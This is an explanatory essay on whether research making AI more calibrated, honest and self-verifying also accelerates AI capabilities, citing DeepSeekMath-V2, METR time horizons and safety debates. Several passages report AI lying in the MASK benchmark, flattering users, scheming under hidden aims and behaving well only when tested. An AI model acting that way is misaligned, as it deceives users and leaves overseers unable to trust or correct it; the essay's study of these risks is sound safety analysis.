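# Does research that makes AI more epistemically reliable also speed up AI capabilities?

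## What epistemic reliability is, and how improving it could speed up AI

Epistemic reliability is how dependably an AI system's beliefs and statements match the truth, and how well its confidence matches its chance of being right. Some researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, want to improve it because people already rely on these systems for advice and science, and may come to rely on them to make later systems safe. But a more reliable system is also better at research, and AI companies can use it to build more powerful AI sooner, which would leave less time to make that AI safe.

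Mathematical proof is a clear example. Developers commonly teach mathematics to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and receives a numerical reward whenever its final answer is right. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix two weaknesses of this method. A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and a problem that asks for a proof often has no final answer to check. Models trained this way often judged proofs valid despite obvious gaps.

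The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, first trained a verifier, a model that grades proofs. Mathematicians supplied the example grades: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors, 0 for a fatally flawed one. The model that writes the proofs then had to produce both a proof and a written assessment of that proof, with a grade. Provided that the output follows the required format, its reward is

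R = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × S × Q

where P is the verifier's grade for the proof, S is 1 minus the gap between the model's own grade and the verifier's, and Q is the quality of the written assessment. Take a worthless proof, so that P is 0. If the model presents it as perfect, S is also 0 and the reward is nothing. If the model correctly reports that the proof fails, and why, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof that the model recognises as correct earns the full 1. The best policy under this rule is to find and mend errors before answering, and to report the ones that remain.

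The finished system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it could not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its own proof. These scores result from the whole method, including heavy computation (64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 checks of each, and up to 16 rounds of revision), so they do not show how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed.

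Safety researchers have good reason to want such a method. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), the safety researcher Abram Demski describes asking the models of that time for help with his technical problems and getting proofs that looked plausible but assumed their conclusion in one of the steps. He often stopped reading the output altogether. Capabilities researchers, who work to make AI systems more able, want the same method because it helps models solve more problems.

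### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Reliability is more than a high share of right answers. Suppose that a model declares every proof valid, and that someone tests it on ten proofs that all happen to be valid. It scores ten out of ten, yet it would have given the same verdict on a flawed proof. What it lacks is truth-tracking: forming and revising beliefs so that they follow the facts, and would have differed had the facts differed. ("Belief" here means only whatever the system represents internally as true or likely. Nobody needs to settle whether machines have beliefs in a fuller sense.)

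*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and much of the later dispute is about whether this division is valid. Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated system is right on 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence. Honesty is how closely what the system says matches what it internally represents as true.

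Imagine three models that each answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A's internal confidence in every answer is 90%, and its stated confidence is also 90%. For Model B, both are 60%. Model C's internal confidence is 60%, but its stated confidence is 90%.

| Model | Right answers | Internal estimate | Stated confidence | Statements calibrated? | Honest about confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
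| A | 60 of 100 | 90% | 90% | No | Yes |
| B | 60 of 100 | 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 60 of 100 | 60% | 90% | No | No |

All three are equally accurate. Model A is honest but mistaken about itself, while model C has a sound estimate and misreports it. Users can't tell these two apart, because both give the same answers with the same confidence. Only evidence about their internal workings could distinguish them. This matters for complaints from working mathematicians. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt said of AI systems that bury a crucial mistake inside a tedious calculation: "The models are not very honest." In the strict sense used here, they might be dishonest, like model C, or overconfident, like model A. Model A needs a better estimate of its own chances, whereas model C needs to report the one it has.

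Neither remedy would raise the score above 60, so one can hope to improve calibration and honesty without making a model more capable. But a model can become a better research tool even when its accuracy stays the same. Model B is perfectly calibrated but not very useful, because it says 60% every time and gives no hint as to which answers are wrong. Suppose a model D says 90% on half of the questions and gets 45 of those 50 right, and says 30% on the other half and gets 15 right. It also has 60 right answers and perfect calibration, but a researcher who keeps only its confident answers has 45 true ones and 5 false ones, which is a much better basis for further work. A standard measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Models A and C score 0.33, model B 0.24 and model D 0.15.

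In the DeepSeek work, one part of epistemic reliability improved without another. The first verifier could receive full reward for giving a flawed proof the right grade, even if it invented the flaws it described. Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the alleged flaws existed, and added its judgement to the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by that checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its grades stayed the same.

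### Four routes to faster AI

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a side effect of pursuing a safety goal that raises general capabilities or only brings more capable systems sooner. General capabilities are abilities useful across most tasks, such as prediction, reasoning, planning and research. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not treat them as bad in themselves, because a more capable system may avoid more failures, though it may also do more damage. But they argue that a researcher who improves a safety score and general capabilities together cannot be sure of having reduced the total risk. They state that raising accuracy advances general capabilities. Improving the other parts of reliability has a less obvious effect on capabilities, which could happen in four ways.

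*The model itself improves.* A model that can recognise its own errors can discard or fix them. When Shao and colleagues had a model attempt each of a set of Olympiad-level problems 32 separate times, the proofs it graded highest were much better than its average attempt. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained only to check their own solutions with models trained to produce better ones. On six mathematical benchmarks, the models trained only to check solved problems about as well as the others, sometimes better, and with shorter reasoning. This suggests that checking and solving draw on much the same skill, but the result may not carry over to the largest systems, since at least one of the models was very small by current standards (1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model).

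*Others copy the method.* A method can spread even if the safety researcher's own model is weak. To keep its verifier ahead of an improving prover, the DeepSeek team built an automatic labelling process. It runs many independent checks on each new proof, uses further checks to confirm or reject the faults they find, and then grades the proof. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced human graders entirely. The process isn't specific to honest reporting. A company could use it to produce training material for ever harder proofs, and might adapt it to other subjects where finding an error is easier than avoiding one. Hendrycks and Mazeika give an older example, training language models on users' preferences. Some researchers count this as safety work because it steers a model towards what people want. Developers have applied it to summarising, question answering and writing code, and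 because users prefer smarter models, it can amount to making models smarter.

*The product sells better.* Unreliable output wastes users' money and labour. In the second round of First Proof, a test in which mathematicians set AI systems unpublished-style research problems and experts grade the answers, some systems ran up almost $1,000 in charges on a single problem and still got it wrong, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The best entry got six or seven of the ten problems essentially right, but graders had to sift through a large volume of worthless text. A system that stopped and reported failure would have saved the buyer some money and the graders some work. Google already presents this as a selling point. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, write that the company's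 mathematical research agent, Aletheia, can admit that it has failed to solve a problem, and that this made the researchers who used it more efficient, though they give no figure. If customers pay more for such systems, companies can spend more on computing and staff for the next generation, but it is hard to know how much of that money they would have received anyway.

*AI research becomes automated sooner.* Even a low error rate can ruin a long project. Suppose that a research task has 20 steps, that an error in any one ruins the result, and that errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task correctly about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 82%. Noticing errors helps in a similar way, because the system can go back and fix them before they affect later steps. Until systems are reliable enough, people have to check their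 work, and the time this takes limits how much of it a company can use. InfoQ (2026), reporting on a paper by Aletheia's developers, says they found the system more prone to error than human experts, even with its built-in verifier. *Turing Agent* (2026), from a group centred on the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, calls ensuring the correctness of the growing number of AI-written proofs a fundamental challenge. Its system translates proofs into a form that a computer can check mechanically and sometimes finds simpler proofs in the process, so work on reliability can also produce new research directly.

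This last route worries people most because AI that does AI research could produce better AI, which would then do the research faster. Forecasts of how fast this might go vary widely. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* gathers several, all from January 2026 or earlier. In one, specialists gave a 20% chance that AI research and development would run three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Another gave about a 60% chance that, once AI research is fully automated, more than three years of progress would happen in less than one. None of the forecasts separates safety research from other AI research, so they leave open whether more reliable AI would help safety research first, which is what we would most like to know.

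### Why the order of progress matters

The usual standard for safety research is differential progress, which means advancing safety by more than the capabilities that create the danger. Few people in this debate think the research must have no effect on capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers report how a method changes general capabilities alongside the safety score it was meant to improve. More capable models tend to score better on some safety tests anyway, so an improvement counts for more when it exceeds what greater capability alone would have produced.

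Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, described the limiting case in a comment on Demski's post, where the helpful abilities and the dangerous ones are the same. A project that brings both forward by a day gains nothing. Safety researchers could get equally helpful AI by waiting six months. They need more time between the arrival of AI that can help them and the arrival of AI that can do catastrophic harm.

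The catastrophe in question is usually a loss of human control over AI systems more capable than people. Those who fear it care about when such systems arrive because adding people doesn't speed up some of the preparation. Suppose a theory of how to build these systems safely needs three stages of four years each, and each stage depends on the one before. A hundred extra researchers will not deliver it before year twelve. If dangerous AI would have arrived in year thirteen and now arrives in year eleven, the theory comes too late, however much other safety work got done in the meantime. Laws and treaties are also hard to speed up. Someone who thinks most of the remaining work is of this kind will care a lot about losing a year, while someone who expects AI systems to do most of the work will care more about how good those systems are when they do it. Many in the second group are thinking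 of a handoff, in which people leave most safety research and the decisions around it to AI systems.

The most abstract research on epistemic reliability consists of theories of rational belief, which describe how an ideal reasoner would assign and revise probabilities. Demski's favoured example is logical induction, a formal account of how to hold graded beliefs about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved. He would like to see whether its ideas could improve today's models, but he notes that several people he knows have long considered this a risk because it could speed up capabilities. Work on calibration, honesty and hallucination (a model's confident production of invented facts or sources) is closer to everyday engineering. Forecasting research tries to make AI systems better at assigning probabilities to future events, and these forecasts can eventually be checked against what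 happens. Work on conceptual reasoning deals with questions whose answers are hard to verify, as in philosophy or strategy. Researchers can pursue most of these aims through further training or through elicitation, which means getting better performance from an existing model, for example by prompting.

Some of these projects carry more risk than others. A method that corrects a system's confidence in its answers without changing the answers would speed up AI mainly by making the system easier to sell or to trust with long tasks. Better conceptual reasoning would change what the system can work out.

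Critics of this research argue that the weaknesses that make AI a poor safety researcher are largely the ones that slow AI research in general, so fixing them leaves less time for safety work and should not be a priority. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to focus on the parts of epistemic reliability that can be separated from general capability, especially calibration and honesty, and leave accuracy to others. Demski thinks the larger danger may be slop, AI output that looks convincing but is wrong or empty in ways that are hard to notice, because a company could mistake it for a solution to the safety problem. Others want AI systems to develop particular kinds of judgement, such as philosophical and strategic reasoning, before they acquire more dangerous abilities.

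## The view that reliability research speeds up AI and should not be a priority

Critics of reliability research argue that the same faults hold back safety work and AI research and development (R&D). AI systems misjudge their own conclusions, reason badly about questions that no experiment can settle, and do careless work when nobody can check the result. Fixing these faults for safety work also fixes them for AI companies. The critics add that a skill trained for one purpose tends to carry over to others, and that every project that needs time suffers if powerful AI arrives sooner. They also doubt that the research would achieve its main purpose, because they think the obstacle to leaving safety work to AI systems is that nobody can trust them yet, and greater skill doesn't change that.

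*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an early statement of the concern from the AI safety company Conjecture, addressed people who deliberately advanced capabilities because they believed this would help safety. Conjecture held that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended) should regard faster public progress as obviously bad. The company allowed for exceptions but wanted much stronger evidence for them than people usually offered. The newer argument also covers researchers who would rather not advance capabilities at all.

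### Why a fix for safety is a fix for everyone

Training that improves a model's advice to safety researchers also improves its advice to AI companies. A safety researcher might ask whether a training method could teach a system to hide its aims, while someone at an AI company might ask which of five ideas for a new model deserves a month of expensive computing. Neither can run the decisive experiment first, so both need a model that can assess incomplete evidence well and report its confidence.

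Critics accept that safety research probably needs more conceptual breakthroughs than capabilities research does, and that better philosophical reasoning would help safety more than AI R&D. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model and see whether its scores rise, while safety researchers often have no such test, particularly for systems that don't exist yet. But critics doubt that anyone can teach a model philosophical reasoning in isolation. To become good at philosophy, a model may have to become good at reasoning about messy problems in general. A company could also use a technique that draws out philosophical skill to draw out research skill.

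Critics cite the instruction to "think step by step" as a warning. It began as an easy way to get better answers from existing models and later helped inspire reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Critics also cite cases in which training on logic puzzles improved scores on unrelated mathematics tests.

Proponents accept that their argument would be much weaker if someone found a technique that improved one narrow skill in a language model and relied on nothing that would work elsewhere. WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* suggests a way to look for something similar. The post describes "strong pushback about dual-use" against the goal of improving AI reasoning, meaning the complaint that the work would serve dangerous ends as well as safe ones. In response, it proposes listing the desirable qualities of reasoning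 and measuring whether improving each of them also raises undesirable ones. For example, researchers could train a model until its probability estimates no longer contradicted one another, then test whether it had become more willing or more able to deceive.

In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) worries more about deception. The paper argues that today's AI systems already have somewhat wrong aims, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming, which means secretly working towards those aims while appearing to cooperate. Better conceptual reasoning would therefore bring schemers sooner and leave people less opportunity to get useful narrow work out of systems that don't scheme. The researchers williawa is answering had considered this danger and thought it much more important than any effect on timelines,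 but they still expect better conceptual reasoning to speed up safety more than scheming.

The two objections are hard to reconcile. williawa treats weak conceptual reasoning as almost independent of a system's overall capability, whereas the argument from shared weaknesses depends on a close connection between them. But if the connection is close, better conceptual reasoning shortens the time left for safety work, and even if it is loose, supporters of the research still have to show that the improvement won't produce schemers.

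### How small errors add up

How much a fix would speed up AI R&D depends on how far errors limit it now. The earlier example of a 20-step task, in which errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, follows a general formula: a system that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, a project of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. At p = 0.999, it succeeds 90% of the time. The length that the system completes half the time is

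n = ln 0.5 / ln p

which is about 69 steps at 0.99 and about 693 at 0.999. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it makes projects ten times as long feasible.

Better self-knowledge can produce the same gain without making each step more accurate. If a system errs once in 100 steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, it leaves one uncorrected error per 1,000 steps. Its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors.

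Real projects don't fit these assumptions. A system that misunderstands the task at the start may get everything else wrong, however careful it is at each step. Many errors do no lasting harm because they are obvious at once, as when a program crashes. Steps also differ in difficulty. If a project has 99 easy steps and one that the system can't do, the system needs a new skill, and taking more care with the easy steps won't help.

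Tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, give a rough check. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then sees which tasks an AI system can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). In late 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, compared with the 80% horizon of about 93 minutes that a constant risk would give.

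The size of the gap partly supports the critics, because it shows that unreliability severely limited how the model could be used. A company that could tolerate failure half the time could have given it tasks of nearly five hours, but one that could tolerate failure only a fifth of the time was limited to tasks of half an hour. However, the gap also suggests that the model failed at some short tasks and succeeded at some long ones, which looks more like missing skills than random slips. Greater care at every step might therefore have helped less than the formula predicts. The estimates were also very uncertain, with a range for the 50% horizon from under two hours to more than twenty, and results on tasks with clear scoring reveal little about conceptual work.

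Newer figures don't establish how large the gap is now. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview has already reached that length at a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is growing, though, and the UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put its doubling time at 4.2 months. Ordinary development is already making systems more reliable on tasks of this sort, which gives critics some reason to think that safety researchers needn't do this work for the companies.

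More direct evidence comes from inside a company. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This figure covers only successes, and a person might intervene to make a decision as well as to correct a mistake, so it isn't an error rate. But it does mean that automated research at OpenAI still takes a good deal of people's attention. If a system could reliably detect when it needed help, nobody would have to watch it the rest of the time, and one researcher could supervise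 many more systems. The self-knowledge that safety researchers want would then directly speed up OpenAI's research.

### What an earlier arrival costs

Suppose 500 people work on safety and dangerous AI is five years away, which gives them 2,500 person-years to prepare. If reliability research makes dangerous AI arrive six months sooner, they lose 250 person-years, the same as having 50 fewer people over the five years. The same research could make up for this by giving them better tools. If everyone became 11% more productive, they would get as much done in four and a half years as they would otherwise have done in five.

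Better tools help much less with work that mainly needs calendar time. Critics give the examples of winning support for a pause in AI development, raising money for a promising new safety method, and developing compute verification, which would let one country or company check how another is using its AI chips. AI could help with some of the engineering for verification, but factories would still have to produce the equipment and governments would have to agree to install it. If a campaign needs five years and gets four and a half, an 11% gain in research productivity does not make up for the lost six months.

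Better AI might even set some of these projects back. A system that could argue well for a pause could also argue well against one, and AI companies have the most computing power and the best models, some of which they may not release. Critics therefore expect the companies to gain more than the campaigners from any improvement in the relevant skills.

How much this time is worth depends on whether a pause could happen. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, examines the question in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The risk of human extinction is 50% if one country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the first country has good reason to rush too, since 50% is better than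 60% and it would rather hold the resulting power itself. But rushing while the rival waits raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and the power may not be worth that.

In this model, a pause could last without either country acting against its own interests, provided that each believes the other will wait. Campaigns, negotiations and verification can create that belief, and they take time. But the model's numbers are illustrative, and Carlsmith notes that a country whose leaders don't believe in the danger may rush no matter what the other does. He also worries that international restraint could concentrate power. Someone who thinks a pause is hopeless or harmful loses much of this reason to resist reliability research. Some of it remains because safety research also takes time, even if, as Carlsmith points out, AI systems do most of the work.

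People also disagree about how much preparation time would be lost if the research sped up AI. Some safety researchers think that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. If a technique gets more out of existing models this year, it uses up a gain that someone would otherwise have made next year, perhaps at a more dangerous moment. Bringing progress forward by six months would then take away less than six months of preparation. Conjecture rejected arguments of this kind, along with the argument that others would do the work anyway, as too weak to justify advancing capabilities on purpose. It is also hard to argue that outsiders can barely affect the companies' progress while calling conceptual reasoning neglected and easy to improve. If the companies have missed easy improvements, outsiders could speed up progress by finding them, unless the skill has little to do with general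 capability.

### Whether skill or trust blocks a handoff

Many supporters of reliability research hope it will let people hand safety research over to AI systems. The systems would have to be good at the research, and people would have to be able to trust them with it. Critics expect trust to be the harder condition. Current systems flatter their users, make dishonest statements and depart from the character their developers tried to give them. Developers don't know how to prevent these faults reliably, and more aggressive training may add worse ones. But research skill will probably come with larger models or from the companies' own efforts to teach it, so safety researchers who work on skill may be supplying something that would have arrived in time without them.

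A story in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* shows why good behaviour is weak evidence of trustworthiness. Slow-witted demons enslave a man and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. They then plan to make a million copies of him, give the copies great strength and let them into the realm that is the source of the demons' power. But the demons know only how he behaves while they can punish him. Making him better at their spell research would make the plan more dangerous, because it would not make him more loyal.

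Still, skill and trust overlap more than this argument allows. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which makes the case for preparing a handoff, lists sound judgement where feedback is poor as one requirement for a trustworthy system. A system can sincerely recommend a safety plan that doesn't work, and people who follow it will be no safer than if it had lied. Research on honesty addresses the lack of trust that critics consider the most important obstacle, so this part of their case counts against improving accuracy and conceptual skill far more than against improving honesty.

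The critics are unsure whether research on these skills would do more harm than good. They are also unsure whether a handoff is a good idea, and whether a lack of trust is what will prevent it. They call the research a bad bet because other work is about as promising and mostly avoids its risks. One alternative is to study models that recognise when someone is testing them, since such a model may behave well only during the test. Another is to study systematically how the middle stages of training shape a model's behaviour.

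Critics admit that these alternatives also carry some risk of speeding up AI, just as training on users' preferences did. Teaching systems not to cheat on their tasks would make them better assistants for any researcher, including one at OpenAI who now has to intervene in their work. The recommendation therefore depends on the alternatives speeding up AI less than reliability research does, and nobody has measured how much less.

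### Whether safety research should stop altogether

A few people go much further and argue that all safety research should stop. They say it mostly solves the easy problems of existing systems, and that companies get the solutions for free and so have better products to sell. Fixing the visible failures may also leave the ones that nobody can anticipate. On this view, safety and capabilities research differ mostly in name.

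Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger quoted by Astral Codex Ten, shares that premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. He says that alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the aims their makers intend, "is simply capabilities research", because it consists of fixing particular bugs. He compares it to aviation safety, where engineers who find metal fatigue in an engine introduce inspections without needing a grand theory of why aircraft crash. He therefore thinks a pause would be pointless, since researchers would find nothing deep without new systems to study, and he expects alignment to happen by default. Whether the shared premise favours stopping the research or carrying on with everything depends on whether people could still correct their mistakes after a failure. Engineers can investigate a crash and change the next aircraft, but a loss of control over AI might leave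 nobody able to make such a change.

The main reply to the call to stop safety research is that stopping would give up all of that research to gain a few months at most. Suppose that ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and that they are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress would speed up by at most 10%, so five years of progress would arrive at most about five and a half months early. The side effects of real safety research should be much smaller than that, because most of its effort does not go into capabilities.

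The calculation's weak point is its assumption that influence is proportional to staff. A single widely useful technique can have far more influence than the number of people who developed it would suggest, and critics would say that training on preferences was one. The calculation also assumes that safety research achieves something. If the research does nothing for the systems that could cause a catastrophe, even a short delay in building them is worth more. Defenders answer that people usually solve hard problems by solving easier versions first, as engineers learned to control simpler machines before they landed rockets on barges. Critics want reason to think that safety research will be ready before the dangerous systems are, which ordinary progress on today's models doesn't provide.

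Some organisations have moved away from technical research without accepting that it does harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest in the field, turned to advocacy because it judged that technical work was unlikely to succeed in time. Carlsmith supports a large effort to restrain AI development but disagrees with those who want the field to abandon technical progress and promote restraint almost exclusively. He thinks that even if alignment proves difficult, it is well worth trying to learn how to make AI systems safe, especially those that will do alignment research.

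## The view that only the separable parts should be worked on

Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, share the critics' worry but draw a narrower conclusion. They want safety researchers to work on the parts of reliability that can improve without making a model more capable in general, and to leave the rest alone. They set this out in 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their guide to risk analysis as a supplement to the series.

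The rule is strict because they hoped to bring in many machine-learning researchers who had no special interest in catastrophic risk. A side effect that does little harm when ten people work on a problem may do a lot when a thousand do. They therefore recommend an area to the wider field only if they expect its effect on general capabilities to stay minimal at that scale. They say there would be more reason to accept some advance in capabilities if safety research ever stalled because it needed more capable models, but they counted over a dozen lines of work that could go ahead without it.

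### Why truth is too broad a target

An obvious goal for safety research is a model that never tells its users anything false. Training that penalises every falsehood pushes a model to make fewer mistakes as well as to tell fewer lies, and to make fewer mistakes it needs to understand the world better. On questions that nobody has answered yet, it would have to work as researchers do, gathering evidence, comparing explanations and identifying which experiment could distinguish between them. Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that models that sought the truth as far as possible would be "general research bots" rather than fact-checkers, and that people would probably use them for capabilities research.

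Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and give up accuracy as a safety goal. They support the split with a comparison to people, who can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. This makes it plausible that a machine could have intellectual virtues without moral ones. The comparison doesn't settle whether anyone can train a machine to be honest without also improving its intellect.

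### Moving along a trend and shifting it

To apply the rule, researchers have to know whether a better safety score reflects anything more than a better model. Hendrycks and Woodside illustrate this with models that classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. For each model, they plot accuracy, which is the share of photographs it labels correctly, and anomaly detection, which is how well it detects images unlike those it was trained on.

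The anomaly score is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen anomalous image as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

Anomaly detection tends to improve as accuracy rises, so a researcher can raise the safety score by building a better classifier. But if the trend continued to 100% accuracy, AUROC would reach only about 88%. Given one anomalous image and one ordinary one, a classifier that never mislabelled a photograph would still rate the ordinary image as more anomalous about 12% of the time. To do better, researchers need methods that raise AUROC above the level expected from accuracy alone.

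An invented line that ends at the same point makes the difference clear:

AUROC = 48 + 0.4 × accuracy

The trend predicts an AUROC of 78% at 75% accuracy and 80% at 80% accuracy. A method that moves a model along the trend from 75% to 80% accuracy raises its safety score, the AUROC, by two points, but any other way of reaching 80% accuracy would probably have brought the same gain. A method that raises AUROC to 82% while accuracy stays at 75% puts the model four points above the trend, which is the differential progress that Hendrycks and Woodside want.

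The 88% figure is an extrapolation, and the relationship might change as accuracy approaches 100%. ImageNet accuracy is also only a stand-in for general capability. A method could leave accuracy unchanged and still make models cheaper to train, and Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that the plot leaves out computing costs, data requirements and ease of use. But the comparison is useful well beyond image models, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) extended it to many other safety tests.

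Even within one area, some methods pass this test and others fail it. Research on adversarial robustness tries to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Hendrycks and Woodside report that nearly all such methods for image models fail to improve ordinary accuracy, and that training on adversarial images greatly reduces it. For language models, however, trick examples written by people seem to improve general capabilities. Researchers therefore have to measure the side effects of each method rather than infer them from its research area.

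### The verdicts on four areas

Hendrycks and Woodside rated each area from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress they expected from more work). They meant the ratings as rough estimates for 2022. Four of the areas involve epistemic reliability.

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Limit on the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 3 | 3 | 2 | Pursue honesty, not truthfulness in general |
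| Calibration | 2 | 1 | 2 | Keep confidence separate from accuracy |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 | Apply existing abilities; don't advance general research or truth-finding |
| Judgement of political leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 | Keep it targeted; discourage it if it drifts |

Honesty mattered to them mainly because an AI system that planned to turn against people would first have to hide the plan. A tool that detected a conflict between what a model says and what it represents as true might expose the plan in time. They saw little evidence that models become more honest as they become more capable, and thought that a model that is good at lying might even do better by lying. If they are right, ordinary progress won't make models honest, and safety researchers who work on honesty aren't duplicating what companies would do anyway.

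They also list objections to the work, without endorsing all of them. One is that experiments at the time goaded models into lying in contrived situations, and another is that the tools for detecting lies were fragile. A third is that developers who select strongly for models that are both powerful and honest might end up with models that seek power without knowing it. Such a model would sincerely deny having any plan to take control. It would be honest but wrong about itself, and research on honesty alone can't remove that danger.

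*Calibration* passes their test most easily when researchers correct a finished model. In the earlier example, replacing each of model A's 90% confidence figures with 60%, its true success rate, turns it into model B, which has the same answers and internal workings. Hendrycks and Woodside compare the benefit to that of accurate dials in a chemical plant, where operators learn to ignore dials they can't trust.

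They advise against using the Brier score as the main measure of calibration because it mixes calibration with accuracy. The score can be broken down as

Brier score = calibration error + base uncertainty − discrimination

Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the success rate at that confidence. Base uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate. For a model that is right 60% of the time, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Discrimination measures how far the success rate at each level of confidence differs from the overall rate.

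| Model | Calibration error | Base uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always says 90%) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B (always says 60%) | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| D (says 90% or 30%) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The correction that turns A into B removes only the calibration error. B can't become D without information about which of its answers are wrong. A pure measure of calibration does not count this information, so it keeps capability out of the score but also leaves out much of what makes a confidence estimate useful. Hendrycks and Woodside hope that future models will be well calibrated on questions beyond existing human knowledge. A model could achieve this as trivially as B does.

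*Automated moral philosophy* means AI systems that find inconsistencies in ethical views or produce original arguments about what is right. Hendrycks and Woodside value it because powerful AI could make today's moral mistakes last for a very long time. In 2022, they knew of nobody working on it. They want systems that are superhuman at moral philosophy but not at research in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika state that the work should avoid advancing "general research, truth-finding, or contemplation capabilities." Researchers would have to apply models' existing abilities, perhaps by building a system that searches for contradictions between a person's moral judgements.

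Proponents of this view think it can work because skill with vague, abstract questions seems distinct from raw intelligence, and clever, educated people are often not very good at it. But a skill that is rare among clever people may still depend on general intelligence, as skill at chess or physics may. Proponents also expect better general research ability to make the problem more tractable. If existing abilities are too weak for original moral philosophy, safety researchers who follow this rule would have to wait for others to improve those abilities.

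*Machine learning for leaders' judgement* would help politicians avoid rash decisions in emergencies such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. A system could forecast world events, suggest considerations a leader had missed or point out inconsistencies in the leader's thinking. Hendrycks and Woodside call this area tentative and say people should discourage work in it if that work seems to be feeding into general capabilities. They apply the same rule to every new area of safety research.

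### Whether honesty can be separated from accuracy

Hendrycks and Mazeika returned to the split in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty they helped build. To establish what a model believes, the team first asks it a neutral question about a fact three times, and adds two related questions if the fact is a matter of yes or no. They count the model as having a belief only if its answers agree. In a separate conversation, they give it a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. The model has lied if its statement contradicts its belief. Its accuracy is the share of its beliefs that match the facts.

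On 1,500 examples, none of the leading models of early 2025 was clearly honest more than 46% of the time. xAI's Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computing used to train them (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

This is good evidence that scale alone doesn't make models honest, but it may overstate how far honesty declines. Ren and colleagues don't count a model as lying when it has no consistent belief, and smaller models have consistent beliefs less often, so fewer of their false statements can count as lies. Some of the lies are also false text that the model was instructed to write, which is better evidence of when a model obeys than of whether it would hide its own plans.

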